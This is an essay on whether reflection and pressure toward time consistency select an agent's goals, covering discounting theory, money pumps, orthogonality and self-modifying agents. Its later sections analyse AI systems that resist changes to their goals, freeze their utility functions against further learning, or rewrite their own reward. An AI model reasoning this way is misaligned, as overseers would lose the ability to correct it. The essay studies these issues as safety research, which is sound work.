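# Whether pressure toward time consistency and coherence counts as goal selection by reflection

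## The question and the terms it needs

Some agents can examine their own goals and change them. People do this when they notice that two of their ambitions conflict, and an advanced AI system might do it by rewriting its own program. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have all asked how this reflection affects an agent's goals. On one view, an agent that thought clearly enough about what it wanted would come to want certain things and give up others. On a more modest view, reflection only removes goals with an unworkable form, such as plans the agent will later overturn, and leaves the agent's other goals unchanged. The disagreement matters for AI safety because many arguments about dangerous AI assume that a very capable system could keep a goal such as making paperclips however long it thought about it.

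### A saver whose plans reverse

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of a person who consistently plans to save for retirement because she thinks a decent retirement is essential to her well-being. But as each opportunity to save comes near, she prefers to spend the money on one more trivial indulgence before she starts saving. Her preference reverses because a reward gains value for her as it gets closer. She ranks the larger, later reward higher while both are far off, but the smaller one overtakes it in value when it is almost within reach. The same thing happens at the next opportunity, and she may end up with a life very unlike the one she wanted.

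She learns nothing new along the way. Strotz (1955) based his account of the problem on this point in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. The consumer he describes correctly foresees his own later desires and means but still abandons his plan.

If the saver reflects on the pattern and becomes consistent, she may have acquired a new goal, or she may have her old goal in a form that lasts. Strotz saw both possibilities in ordinary upbringing. He supposed that most people start out overvaluing satisfactions that come soon, and that parents and social pressure then teach them to plan consistently. In some people this training changes their tastes, and they never wish to restrict their future choices. Others learn only to behave consistently. They keep their original weighting of present against future, which shows in splurges and binges, and they will still restrict their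 future choices when they get the chance. The two kinds of people might keep identical bank balances for years, so consistent behaviour alone does not show whether the goal has changed.

Even when tastes do change, people can disagree about how much. The reformed saver still wants the same comforts and the same old age, and only the weight she gives to different dates has changed.

### Content and structure

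A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Comfort in old age may be a final goal, while money in a pension fund is usually only a means to one. The philosopher Michael Smith uses "final desire" in the same sense. In *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, Smith (2013) follows David Hume in holding that any action has two ingredients, a final desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. The content of a goal is what the agent wants, such as paperclips, knowledge or welfare. Its structure is how the agent's preferences fit together and hold over time.

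Philosophers draw a similar line between substantive rationality, which is responding to good reasons, and structural rationality, which is having attitudes that do not clash. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief he ought to drop, but they can agree that he cannot sensibly hold both. Likewise, people who disagree about whether an end is worth pursuing can agree that something is wrong with an agent who intends the end, believes that it requires a certain step, and does not intend that step. One can make such judgments while abstracting "at least somewhat" from the content of the attitudes, though perhaps not entirely. Some philosophers also deny that the two kinds of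 rationality are ultimately distinct, or reduce one to the other.

A structural filter is a test that removes goals because of their structure, regardless of their content. In reflection, an agent examines its own goals and ways of deciding, and can revise them.

An agent is time-consistent if it still wants to carry out its earlier plan when it has learned nothing new since making it. An agent is coherent if its preferences fit together, and the usual example of incoherence is a cycle of preferences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jay prefers a stimulating, badly paid job to a middling one, and the middling one to a dull, well-paid one. But he prefers the dull job to the stimulating one, because the gap in pay between those two is large enough to matter. Jay therefore has no best option. His preferences could stay the same for decades, so incoherence does not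 require change over time. Preferences can also change over time while remaining coherent at each moment. Strotz's consumer can always rank his options from best to worst, but his ranking changes.

Some authors set a stricter standard for coherence. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, discusses one that also requires desires for things in themselves to be suitably general and to belong to a unified set. He grants that people who want very different things can each still seem to meet it.

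### The orthogonality thesis

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the best-known statement of the view that an agent's intelligence does not determine its final goals. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, an agent at almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. His examples are machines that care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating decimals of pi, or maximizing the number of paperclips.

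Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning". Many philosophers use "rationality" to mean something more demanding, which might include sensitivity to objective reasons or moral facts. Bostrom takes no position on whether an agent could be fully rational in that sense and still want only paperclips. Proving that a goal is irrational therefore doesn't refute his thesis unless one also shows that no agent could have that goal and plan well.

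The thesis also concerns what is logically possible, a point that later discussion has often treated loosely. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) restates it as the claim that people who have trained a very capable system cannot infer from its capability that it has any particular final goal. That reading is sensible, and it differs from the idea that all goals are equally likely. The essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* separates possibility from likelihood and criticizes the literature for wording that invites readers to confuse them. Its example is a sentence by Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, which says that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on final goals. Armstrong probably meant that few pairings of intelligence and goals are impossible, but a reader could easily think he meant that intelligence is about equally likely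 to come with any goal.

Bostrom attached exceptions from the start. A very simple mind might lack the memory for complex motivations. Minds that can modify themselves may face what he calls "dynamical constraints". For example, an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, goes further, writing that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, whether directly ("I want to be much less efficient!") or indirectly, as when an agent wants to impress people who want it to be less efficient. He also excludes goals too complicated to use, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to look up each time. He claims only that, for nearly any goal, a highly intelligent agent with that goal could exist, and does not argue that goals and intelligence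 vary freely in any dynamical sense.

Restricted in this way, the thesis is hard to deny, but it leaves room for a highly intelligent agent that has some goal in January and has reasoned its way out of it by June. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, addresses this possibility more directly. In its weak form, the thesis is only that some possible agent pursues paperclips. In its strong form, such an agent needs no twist, inefficiency or defect in its capacity to examine itself. The entry contrasts this with the view that an AI built to make paperclips would reflect on the goal, reject it as stupid and come to value all sapient life. According to the entry, it would count against the strong form if working out how to go on pursuing paperclips, or what kind of successor would pursue them, turned out to be especially difficult in a way that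 being nice to all sapient life was not.

Arbital reports no sign of this. The simplest formal models of goal-directed agents leave the matter open because their agents cannot modify themselves. But the work on self-modifying agents that Arbital surveys, up to early 2017, allowed a free choice of utility function (a numerical score for outcomes that the agent tries to maximize). This is decent evidence about agents whose preferences a single fixed score can already represent, but not about the saver, whose preferences no such score can represent.

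*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values. It argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence is value-laden from the beginning. Bostrom could accept much of this, because he expects evolved creatures to care about food, injury and offspring, and claims that an artificial mind need not. The objection is stronger against anyone who treats all goals as equally likely.

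### Goals that an agent would keep

An agent that can rewrite itself or build a successor raises the question of whether it would pass on its present goal. Researchers call a property reflectively consistent if an agent that has it can approve a successor that also has it, and reflectively stable if the agent approves only successors that also have it.

Arbital's *Reflective stability* illustrates the difference with a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected result clears some threshold. A satisficer will approve another satisficer as its successor. It may also approve a maximizer, which always looks for the best plan available, because it expects the maximizer to clear the threshold too. Satisficing is therefore reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. Wanting only paperclips is stable, since a paperclip maximizer tries to build only other paperclip maximizers.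 The saver's way of discounting the future isn't even reflectively consistent, at least when she can choose a better successor. She wants next month's self to carry out today's plan, but a self that discounts as she does would spend the money.

An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. As the paperclip case shows, a goal's stability doesn't show that the goal is good.

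In *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2016) imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse it because he foresees that he would then kill people, which he now regards as bad. A paperclip maximizer would refuse a pill for benevolence on the same grounds. Yudkowsky calls a property a reflectively consistent degree of freedom when it can take several values and an agent with any one of them would choose to keep that value. Final goals are his main example, though he thinks that ways of making decisions and prior probabilities (an agent's degrees of belief before it has any evidence) behave similarly.

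A self-improving AI that misunderstands general relativity or plays poker badly will probably fix the fault without anyone's help, because almost any goal gives it a reason to. An AI that wants paperclips instead of human flourishing has no such reason to change its goal, since nothing is wrong by its own standards, and more intelligence makes it better at getting paperclips. The companion entry *Humean degree of freedom* (Yudkowsky, 2016) extends this point to concepts. Which effects of an action count as "important" depends on what one cares about, so an AI asked to report important impacts has to do a calculation that depends on its user's preferences.

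All this describes agents whose goals already have a form they can endorse. An agent like the saver starts with preferences that she has reason to revise by her own standards, and Yudkowsky's argument does not establish what her preferences will be after she revises them.

### Constitutivism

Constitutivism is the view that reasons, or certain ends, follow from what it is to be an agent. Michael Smith defines it in *The Magic of Constitutivism* as the view that we can derive a substantive account of reasons for action "from abstract premises about the nature of action and agency". Constitutivists disagree about which features of agency the derivation should rely on and about whether it yields, for example, a Kantian or a hedonistic account of reasons. Smith argues from coherence to desires to help others and not to interfere with them. According to *Constitutivism on rabbits hats and holy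 grails*, the view is attractive because it would explain the authority of reasons, and perhaps of morality, without metaphysical mystery. The standing worry, as Baiasu (2016) puts it in *Constitutivism and Transcendental Practical Philosophy*, is whether an argument can start from normatively weak premises and end with stronger conclusions.

### What "selecting a goal" could mean

If a constitutivist derivation succeeded, a test that began with structure might end up favouring some contents over others. Whether that, or anything less, counts as selection depends on which of at least three meanings of the word is used.

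In one sense, reflection selects goals by exclusion if an agent will drop some goals after examining them. A requirement to stick to one's plans would exclude the saver's old pattern of preferences, but it would permit both a steady plan to save heavily and a steady plan to spend freely and retire poor.

Choosing among the goals that remain is a stronger form of selection than excluding some. Reflection would have to give the agent a reason to prefer one goal to another when both pass every structural test, such as a reason to pursue knowledge rather than paperclips. Exclusion amounts to choice only if the tests are so strict that just one goal passes.

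People also speak of selection to explain why an agent ends up with the goal it has. A full explanation of the saver's thrift might mention her early tastes, what her parents taught her, and her noticing that she kept breaking her own plans. Reflection could be part of that explanation without having selected anything. Noticing the broken plans may explain why her plan is now steady, while her upbringing explains why it is a plan to save.

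## The test for time consistency and the goals that pass it

Economists analyse cases like the saver's with a discounting model, in which an agent weights rewards by when they arrive. Callender (2021), in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, compares these weights to exchange rates. If Homer will give up one doughnut today only for two tomorrow, a doughnut tomorrow has a weight of 0.5. To score a plan, the agent multiplies each reward by the weight for its date and adds up the results. It then picks the plan with the highest total.

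Suppose a woman's weight for a reward is 1/(1 + delay in days), which is one form of what economists call hyperbolic discounting. She can have $100 on day 30 or $110 on day 31. The value she puts on each payment depends on the day on which she compares them:

| Day of comparison | $100 on day 30 | $110 on day 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100/31 = 3.23 | 110/32 = 3.44 |
| 21 | 100/10 = 10 | 110/11 = 10 |
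| 30 | 100/1 = 100 | 110/2 = 55 |

On day 0 she plans to wait for the larger payment. She values the two payments equally on day 21 and prefers the smaller one after that. By day 30 she values the smaller payment almost twice as much as the larger, so she takes it. According to *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), many people report this pair of preferences.

Her formula stays the same, but the effect of waiting one extra day changes. On day 0, the extra day lowers the weight from 1/31 to 1/32, a loss of about 3 per cent, which a payment 10 per cent larger more than offsets. On day 30, the extra day halves the weight.

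Under geometric discounting (also called exponential discounting), each day of delay multiplies the weight by the same number, γ. A geometric discounter waits for the $110 if γ is above 10/11, or about 0.909, and takes the $100 if it is below, whatever day she makes the comparison. She therefore keeps to her plan, whether that is to wait (as with a γ of 0.95) or to take the smaller sum (as with a γ of 0.8).

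### Strotz's result

Strotz proved that if weights depend only on delay, geometric discounting is the only consistent kind. He illustrates this with a man who decides in 1956 how to divide his consumption between 1957 and 1958, which are then one and two years away. When the man reconsiders in 1957, they are zero and one year away. If D(n) is his weight for a delay of n years, he will confirm his earlier decision only if D(2)/D(1) equals D(1)/D(0). The same reasoning applies to every later pair of neighbouring years, so each weight must be the same multiple of the one before it. Setting D(0) to 1 gives D(n) = γⁿ.

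The result determines the shape of the weights but not how steeply they fall. An agent with γ close to 0 cares about almost nothing beyond the present, while an agent with γ = 1 cares equally about all dates. Both agents are time-consistent, as are the steady saver and the steady spender.

Geometric weights do not guarantee consistency, however, if an agent's γ changes. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) studies such agents, for example a young person who expects to discount differently in middle age. Suppose the woman choosing between $100 and $110 has a γ of 0.95 on day 0, so she plans to wait for the $110. If her γ has dropped to 0.9 by day 30, she values tomorrow's $110 at $99 and takes the $100, even though her weights were geometric on both days.

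### Lattimore and Hutter's theorem

Lattimore and Hutter found the exact condition that the weights have to meet. They allow an agent to use a new list of weights at every step, and write the weight that it gives at step k to a reward at step t as what will here be dₖ(t). The agent is time-consistent if, in every possible environment, its lists always agree about what to do in any situation it might still reach. Their Theorem 13 states that this holds if and only if, for each step k, there is a number αₖ such that

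dₖ(t) = αₖ × d₁(t) for every t ≥ k.

At any later time, the agent may scale its weights on the remaining dates up or down together, but the ratios between them must stay the same as they were at the start.

Consider an agent whose weights on day 1 are 1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for days 1 to 4. On day 2 it could double the remaining weights, giving 1, 0.8 and 0.2 for days 2 to 4, or restart the original list, giving 1, 0.5 and 0.4. Suppose it must choose between a reward of 10 on day 2 and a reward of 15 on day 3. On day 1 it scores them at 5 and 6, so it plans to wait. On day 2, the doubled weights give scores of 10 and 12, and it still waits. The restarted list gives 10 and 7.5, and it abandons the plan.

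One direction of the proof is short. If every remaining weight is multiplied by αₖ, the score of every remaining plan is too. αₖ must be positive, because weights are never negative and each list has at least one positive weight for a date still to come. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number preserves their order, so the best plan is still the best.

For the other direction, suppose an agent is consistent in every environment, and put it in one where it makes a single choice, between a reward a at date s and a reward b at date t. At the start it compares a × d₁(s) with b × d₁(t). Choose a and b so that these are equal and the agent is indifferent. If the ratio between its weights for s and t had changed by step k, it would then strictly prefer one of the rewards. If the other reward had been very slightly larger from the beginning, the agent would have started out strictly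 preferring that one and later reversed its preference, which contradicts the assumption of consistency. So the ratio cannot have changed. This holds for every pair of dates, and since the pairs overlap, a single αₖ works for all of them. A date that had zero weight at the start must keep zero weight.

Strotz's result follows from the theorem. If weights depend only on delay, then on day 2 the agent gives day t + 1 the weight that it gave day t on day 1, so d₂(t + 1) = d₁(t). By the theorem, d₂(t + 1) also equals α₂ × d₁(t + 1). Each weight on the original list is therefore the previous one divided by α₂, so the list is geometric with γ = 1/α₂.

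### A reward postponed forever

A time-inconsistent agent can end up with no reward at all. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that gives full weight to the present step and the next one, and no weight to anything later. At each step it can move up and collect a single reward, or move right and collect nothing yet. The reward for moving up at step t is t/(t + 1), so it grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 as the agent waits.

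At step 1 the agent compares a reward of 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step and moves right, intending to move up at step 2. At step 2 it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and moves right again. The next reward is always slightly larger and within the agent's horizon, so the agent postpones collecting forever and gets nothing, although every plan it made included collecting the reward at the next step.

A geometric discounter in the same position waits for a while and then stops waiting. With a γ of 0.9, for example, it moves right at steps 1 and 2. At step 3 it can have 0.75 now or 0.8 at the next step, which it values at 0.72, so it moves up.

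Most inconsistent agents do much better than the one with the two-step horizon. Programs that play games by searching a fixed number of moves ahead have the same kind of horizon, but Lattimore and Hutter observe that these programs rarely seem to run into serious trouble, presumably because few strategic games reward endless delay. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that an agent whose weights are nearly consistent loses little, judged by its original weights. The loss is at most roughly the sum of the differences between the lists of weights it uses from one step to the next. Rounding errors in a set of geometric weights, for instance, do almost no harm. An agent that narrowly fails the test can therefore have little to gain from passing it.

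### Weights tied to the calendar

An agent can give each calendar date any weight and will pass the test as long as it never changes those weights. Its weights then satisfy dₖ(t) = d₁(t) at every step, so the theorem's condition holds with αₖ = 1. Apart from scaling, every time-consistent agent in Lattimore and Hutter's model has weights of this kind.

One of their examples is an agent with a fixed lifetime, which gives equal weight to all rewards up to a set date and none to later ones. The agent that postponed its reward forever also began with a list of weights that were ones followed by zeros, but its cutoff moved ahead one step each time the agent did. The end of a fixed lifetime doesn't move. In the same environment, an agent whose lifetime ended at step 5 would wait until step 5 and collect 5/6.

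Strotz distinguishes between delay and date. He remarks that he might care about drinking champagne next September 26 because the day is a certain distance away, or because it is his birthday. Only a weight based on distance will change as the day approaches.

Even a hyperbolic discounter can pass the test if it measures time from a fixed date. In *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency*, Drouhin (2019) gives the example of an agent that on day t assigns a weight of t/s to a reward on day s. The weight is 1 for a reward that day and falls towards zero for later rewards, steeply at first and then more slowly. On day 10, this agent values $100 on day 30 at 33.3 and $110 on day 31 at 35.5. On day 30, the values are 100 and 106.5. The order can never reverse because both values grow by the same factor as time passes. Drouhin also describes an agent that passes while caring more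 about consumption in summer than in winter.

A more familiar case is someone who weights each future year by her chance of living to see it. Because the risk of death rises with age, that chance does not fall by the same proportion every year, so her weights are not geometric. She is still time-consistent, because each birthday she reaches raises her chances of reaching all later ones by the same factor, which leaves the ratios between those chances unchanged.

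Philosophers call preferences about when things happen time biases. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, calls a bias "uncentered" if it does not depend on where a date lies relative to the present, and notes that many arguments against other time biases do not apply to uncentered ones. The argument from time consistency is an example, since an agent that gave zero weight to every Tuesday would still be time-consistent.

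Drouhin argues that readers have misunderstood how much Strotz's theorem excludes. Strotz multiplied a weight based on delay by a momentary utility that could vary with the calendar date. Any calendar-based pattern of concern can therefore be written in his form by splitting it into a geometric weight and a correction for each date, then counting the correction as part of how much consumption is worth on that date. So Drouhin calls the geometric form in Strotz's theorem a "mathematical artefact". The theorem forces an agent's concern for the future to fall off geometrically only if the same consumption is worth the same at every date.

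### Whether weights should follow delay

The assumption that weights depend only on delay is separate from time consistency. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, calls this assumption time invariance. Preferences are time-invariant if the agent judges every payment by its distance from the present, whatever the date. They are stationary if, on any given day, delaying two payments equally doesn't change how the agent ranks them. Halevy proved that any two of the three properties (time invariance, stationarity and time consistency) imply the third.

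The woman with hyperbolic weights is time-invariant but not stationary, so she cannot be consistent. Drouhin's agent with weights of t/s is consistent but not stationary, so it cannot be time-invariant. Millner and Heal (2018) point out that some researchers have used "time consistency" to mean the combination of time invariance and stationarity. That combination implies consistency, but the stricter usage wrongly excludes some consistent agents, such as Drouhin's.

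Halevy tested the three properties on economics students in Vancouver. They chose between a payment now and a payment a week later, and between the same two sums paid in four and five weeks. Four weeks later they made the second choice again, with the earlier payment now due at once. The analysis covered 117 students in the main experiment and 59 in a follow-up. More than half were time-consistent, but only about three-quarters of these had stationary preferences. The rest kept to their earlier choices even though their preferences lacked the stationarity that geometric discounting requires. About half of the inconsistent students did have stationary preferences, so their change of mind could not have been predicted from their first set of answers.

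The sums were small, about $10 or $100, and Halevy suggests that some students may have changed their answers because they unexpectedly needed cash. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how people weigh time itself, but it does count against treating time invariance as a safe assumption about everyone.

Time invariance requires more than settled tastes, as the philosopher Schwarz shows in *Time consistency and stationarity*. A woman might like a glass of wine now and then, but not every day. She had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, but she knows that she will have some in nine days. She prefers wine today to no wine today, and she prefers no wine in ten days to wine in ten days. When the tenth day comes she will still prefer no wine, so she is time-consistent. Yet although her tastes have not changed, she is neither stationary nor time-invariant, because what she wants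 "today" depends on what she drank the day before.

Many economists and philosophers came to treat geometric discounting as a requirement of rationality. Callender traces this to Strotz's theorem, which they took to show that any other pattern produces preference reversals that others could exploit. The economist Paul Samuelson, who introduced the geometric model in 1937, did not claim that rationality required it. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) notes that he chose the model because it was easy to work with, and quotes him on the "arbitrariness" of its assumptions. Callender thinks that discounting in other ways is often rational. In a later paper, *Temporal neutrality implies exponential temporal discounting*, he derives stationarity from a strict form of temporal neutrality, which is roughly the idea that an event's position in time should not matter in itself. He also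 explains how one could resist the argument.

Time consistency excludes very little unless there is an independent reason to make weights depend only on delay. An agent can start with any pattern of concern for the future and pass the test by keeping to it. If weights must depend only on delay and the same reward is worth the same at every date, the agent has only one number left to choose, its discount factor γ.

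### What the rewards are for

Even this strict version of the test does not determine what the agent wants. In Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, a reward is just a number, which could stand for a meal, a paperclip or a proof. The number can also depend on what happened before. In one of their examples, a diner prefers pizza to pasta but dislikes eating the same thing two evenings in a row. A similar reward would fit Schwarz's wine drinker. Strotz likewise lets momentary utility depend on the agent's activities in any way, however complicated, as long as it does not depend on the present date.

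If an agent that gets one unit of reward for each paperclip passes the test, it would also pass if it got one unit for each theorem it proved instead, because the weights, totals and comparisons between plans stay the same for any given series of rewards. For the same reason, an agent that failed with the paperclip reward would fail in the same way with the theorem reward.

Strotz's proviso about the present date rules out some changes of mind. Drouhin shows that a consistent agent may value the same thing differently at different dates, as long as its view of each date stays the same. An agent that has always wanted paperclips in odd years and staples in even years passes. An agent fails if this year it wants only paperclips for the rest of time and next year it will want only staples, because it will overturn its own plans. It would also fail if it wanted staples first and paperclips later.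 Time consistency requires the agent to stop switching but gives it no reason to settle on one product over the other.

The test excludes the goal of the agent with the two-step horizon, which wants a reward soon. One could object that timing is sometimes part of what an agent wants, but this goal fails because "soon" refers to a later time at each step. It would fail in the same way whether the reward were money, paperclips or knowledge.

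## Why and how an inconsistent agent revises itself

An agent can be time-inconsistent and see nothing wrong with that. It has a reason to revise itself only if staying as it is would get it less of something it already wants.

### Money pumps

In 1955 Donald Davidson, J. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes showed how an agent with cyclic preferences can lose money through a series of trades, each of which it prefers to make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this "money pump" with Alex, who prefers computer A to computer B, B to C, and C to A. He will pay a dollar to swap a computer for one he prefers. He starts with computer C and $100, then gets three unexpected offers.

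| Trade | Alex gives | Alex gets | Cash left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C and $1 | B | $99 |
| 2 | B and $1 | A | $98 |
| 3 | A and $1 | C | $97 |

After the third trade he has his old computer back and is $3 poorer. His preferences are the same as before, so he would accept the same offers again.

Time inconsistency can cost an agent money too. Suppose the woman who weights a reward by 1/(1 + delay in days) owns a claim to $100 on day 30. On day 0 that claim is worth $3.23 to her and a claim to $110 on day 31 is worth $3.44, so she will pay 20 cents immediately to swap the first for the second. On day 30 the $110 is still a day away and worth only $55 to her, so she will pay $44 to swap it back for $100 immediately. She ends up with $55.80, but would have had $100 if she had refused both trades.

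Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) sets a stricter standard for such cases. The agent must end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. The woman's two trades do not meet this standard, because on day 0 she could predict the second trade and refuse the first. Alex can also protect himself if he knows about all three offers and that they will stop once he refuses one. He sees that if he buys A in the second trade, he will go on to buy C and end up with C and $97. He prefers B and $99, so he stops after the first trade. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports more elaborate pumps that work on agents with cyclic preferences who foresee every offer.

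Foresight does not give the woman everything she wants, either. Even with no trader around, she can see on day 0 that she will not wait for the $110.

Cyclic preferences can ruin someone even without a trader to exploit them. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a "self-torturer" who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Each week he can receive $10,000 for permanently turning it up one setting. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to turn it up. After 1,000 weeks he has $10 million but is in excruciating pain, and he would rather have stayed at zero.

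Alex can escape the pump for good by reversing any one of his three preferences. If he reverses his preference for C over A, his ranking becomes A, B, C. Reversing A over B gives B, C, A, and reversing B over C gives C, A, B. Each reversal puts a different computer at the top, and the threat of losing money gives him no reason to choose one reversal over another.

An agent with cyclic preferences may not need to remove the cycle. Thoma (2017) argues in *Advice for the Steady* that the money-pump argument fails if an agent's preferences between outcomes are the standard for judging its choices. Explaining what is wrong with being money-pumped requires an appeal to more basic desires. But an agent with such desires can avoid the loss without permanently removing the cycle, either by declining to act on a preference at a crucial moment or by adjusting the preference temporarily. According to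 Thoma, these alternatives are unsatisfactory only for an agent that wants its choice dispositions to be stable over time and across situations. The pressure to remove cycles therefore depends partly on a desire that an agent might not have.

### Why an agent protects its goals

Goal-content integrity gives an agent a reason to revise itself that doesn't depend on trades. An agent judges a change to its goals by the goals it has now, which is why Yudkowsky's Gandhi refuses the pill that would make him want to kill.

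Bostrom limits this argument to final goals, since any intelligent agent will change its subgoals as it learns more. He also lists situations in which an agent may deliberately change a final goal because doing so serves its present goals. To make its promises credible, it might adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let others verify the change. It might change its goals to please or frustrate other agents who care what they are. It might have the goal of becoming an agent moved by compassion. Or it might discard a part of its utility function that takes up a lot of storage and is unlikely ever to matter.

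They also favor a change for the woman with hyperbolic weights. If she were offered a pill on day 0 that would make her prefer the $100 from day 22 onwards, by Gandhi's reasoning she should refuse it. But her preference will reverse without any pill, so by the same reasoning she should look for an antidote. An antidote taken on day 0 would be worth 21 cents to her, the difference between 3.44 and 3.23.

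If she keeps her formula, her ranking of the two payments will change, so she can preserve only one of them. Goal-content integrity favours keeping the ranking, because on day 0 she judges the future by how she ranks outcomes on that day.

### Agents that can rewrite their goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when this kind of reasoning protects a goal. In its example, a chess-playing program rewarded for winning discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives every situation the maximum score of 1. Whether the program uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future.

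| Type of agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Does it foresee how a rewrite would change its actions? | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | It makes no difference | Rewrites its goal |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | No | May rewrite itself by accident |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Yes | Keeps its goal |

Suppose the program discounts geometrically with a γ of 0.9, so a steady score of 1 per step adds up to 10. If it keeps trying to win, it expects an average of 0.6 per step, for a total of 6. If it rewrites its goal, it will stop trying to win and average only 0.1 by its original utility function, for a total of 1. The hedonistic agent compares 6 with the 10 it would score under its new utility function, and rewrites itself. The realistic agent compares 6 with 1 and leaves its goal alone. The ignorant agent assumes it will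 play the same moves either way, so it compares 6 with 6 and is indifferent.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent modifies itself, the resulting agent will act as well as the original would have, judged by the original utility function. The agent might still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do.

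Agents in this model have one fixed γ, so their weights are already consistent. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) earlier concluded that an agent would not choose to modify its utility function or its temporal discount. That conclusion does not hold for the woman with hyperbolic weights. If she judges the future realistically by her day-0 weights, she gains by changing the weights she will use on day 30.

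A realistic agent can also make its goals permanent too early. Designers might want an agent's utility function to improve as it learns what people value. Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns, because it judges its future by its current utility function. Its goals from then on would depend on how much it had learned before it could rewrite itself.

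All of this assumes the agent cares about the future. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a proposal for AI systems that accept changes to their goals, begins by setting the discount factor γ to zero. An agent that cares only about the current step has no instrumental reason to protect its goal for later steps.

### Whether rationality requires revision

AI researchers have often gone further and argued that agents are under pressure to become expected utility maximizers, which rank options by the probability-weighted average utility of their possible results. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) disputes the mathematical claim behind this argument. Contrary to what many authors have written, Thornley says, no theorem proves that all agents that cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies, meaning strategies that are worse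 than another they could have followed. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, proves that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility, but not that an agent that violates the axioms will lose anything.

The axiom most open to doubt is completeness, which requires an agent to rank every pair of options or be indifferent between them. The philosopher John Broome uses the biblical story of Abraham to show how an agent without complete preferences can end up worse off through reasonable choices. God has told Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac on a mountain. Abraham cannot rank obeying God against saving Isaac, and he isn't indifferent between them either. He could reasonably set out, and then reasonably turn back at the foot of the mountain. But if he does both, he has badly damaged his son's trust for nothing, and would have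 done better to stay at home.

Thornley describes an agent that avoids such losses by acting consistently with its past choices. If Abraham were such an agent, he would never accept an option worse than one he had already passed up. He could stay at home, or he could set out and obey, but he could not set out and turn back. He would not have to decide whether obedience matters more than his son. Critics respond that, to an observer, such an agent appears to have complete preferences. If so, the order in which it met its options, rather than coherence, determined some of those apparent preferences. The rule does not help Alex, whose preferences have no gaps.

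Another objection is to the claim that an agent must protect its goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. Bostrom's argument relies only on means-rationality. But they argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take the required means to a goal it has, because any failure comes only after it has given up the goal.

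Southan defended *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* in an online discussion of the same title. One critic there gave the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight. The critic argued that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and knows she won't get one unless she keeps the goal. Means-rationality forbids neglecting a necessary means, and Marian neglects one on the first day, even though the wall goes unpainted on the second.

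Southan concedes that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, and argues only that means-rationality does not forbid giving the goal up. He does not predict what an agent will do. Southan defines a goal as an end that the agent intends to bring about, and thinks an agent can foresee that a goal will fail without minding, if it will no longer have that goal by then.

The critic is right about agents that care how the future turns out. Marian cares on the first day whether the wall will be blue, and she can still do something about it then. But if she has only an intention, which may lapse without her minding, Southan and colleagues have a point. Likewise, the woman with hyperbolic weights has a reason to prevent the reversal if she cares on day 0 about getting the larger payment, but if she merely intends to wait, she loses nothing by dropping the intention on day 22.

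The philosophers Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss defend a more general view, time-slice rationality. On this view, whether an agent is rational at a given moment depends only on its state at that moment. Its earlier and later selves have no more authority over it than other people do. The woman on day 0 prefers $110 and plans accordingly, and the woman on day 30 prefers $100 and takes it. Neither has made a mistake. If they do badly together, that is no more a failure of rationality than when two people with opposed aims get in each other's way.

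Other philosophers judge a way of deciding by how well the agents who follow it do. *Rationality and Success* (Greene 2013) argues that rationality ought to be an asset, and that always choosing what is best at the moment makes some agents predictably less successful. This argument will not persuade someone who asks whose success counts, since the woman on day 0 and the woman on day 30 disagree about which result is better.

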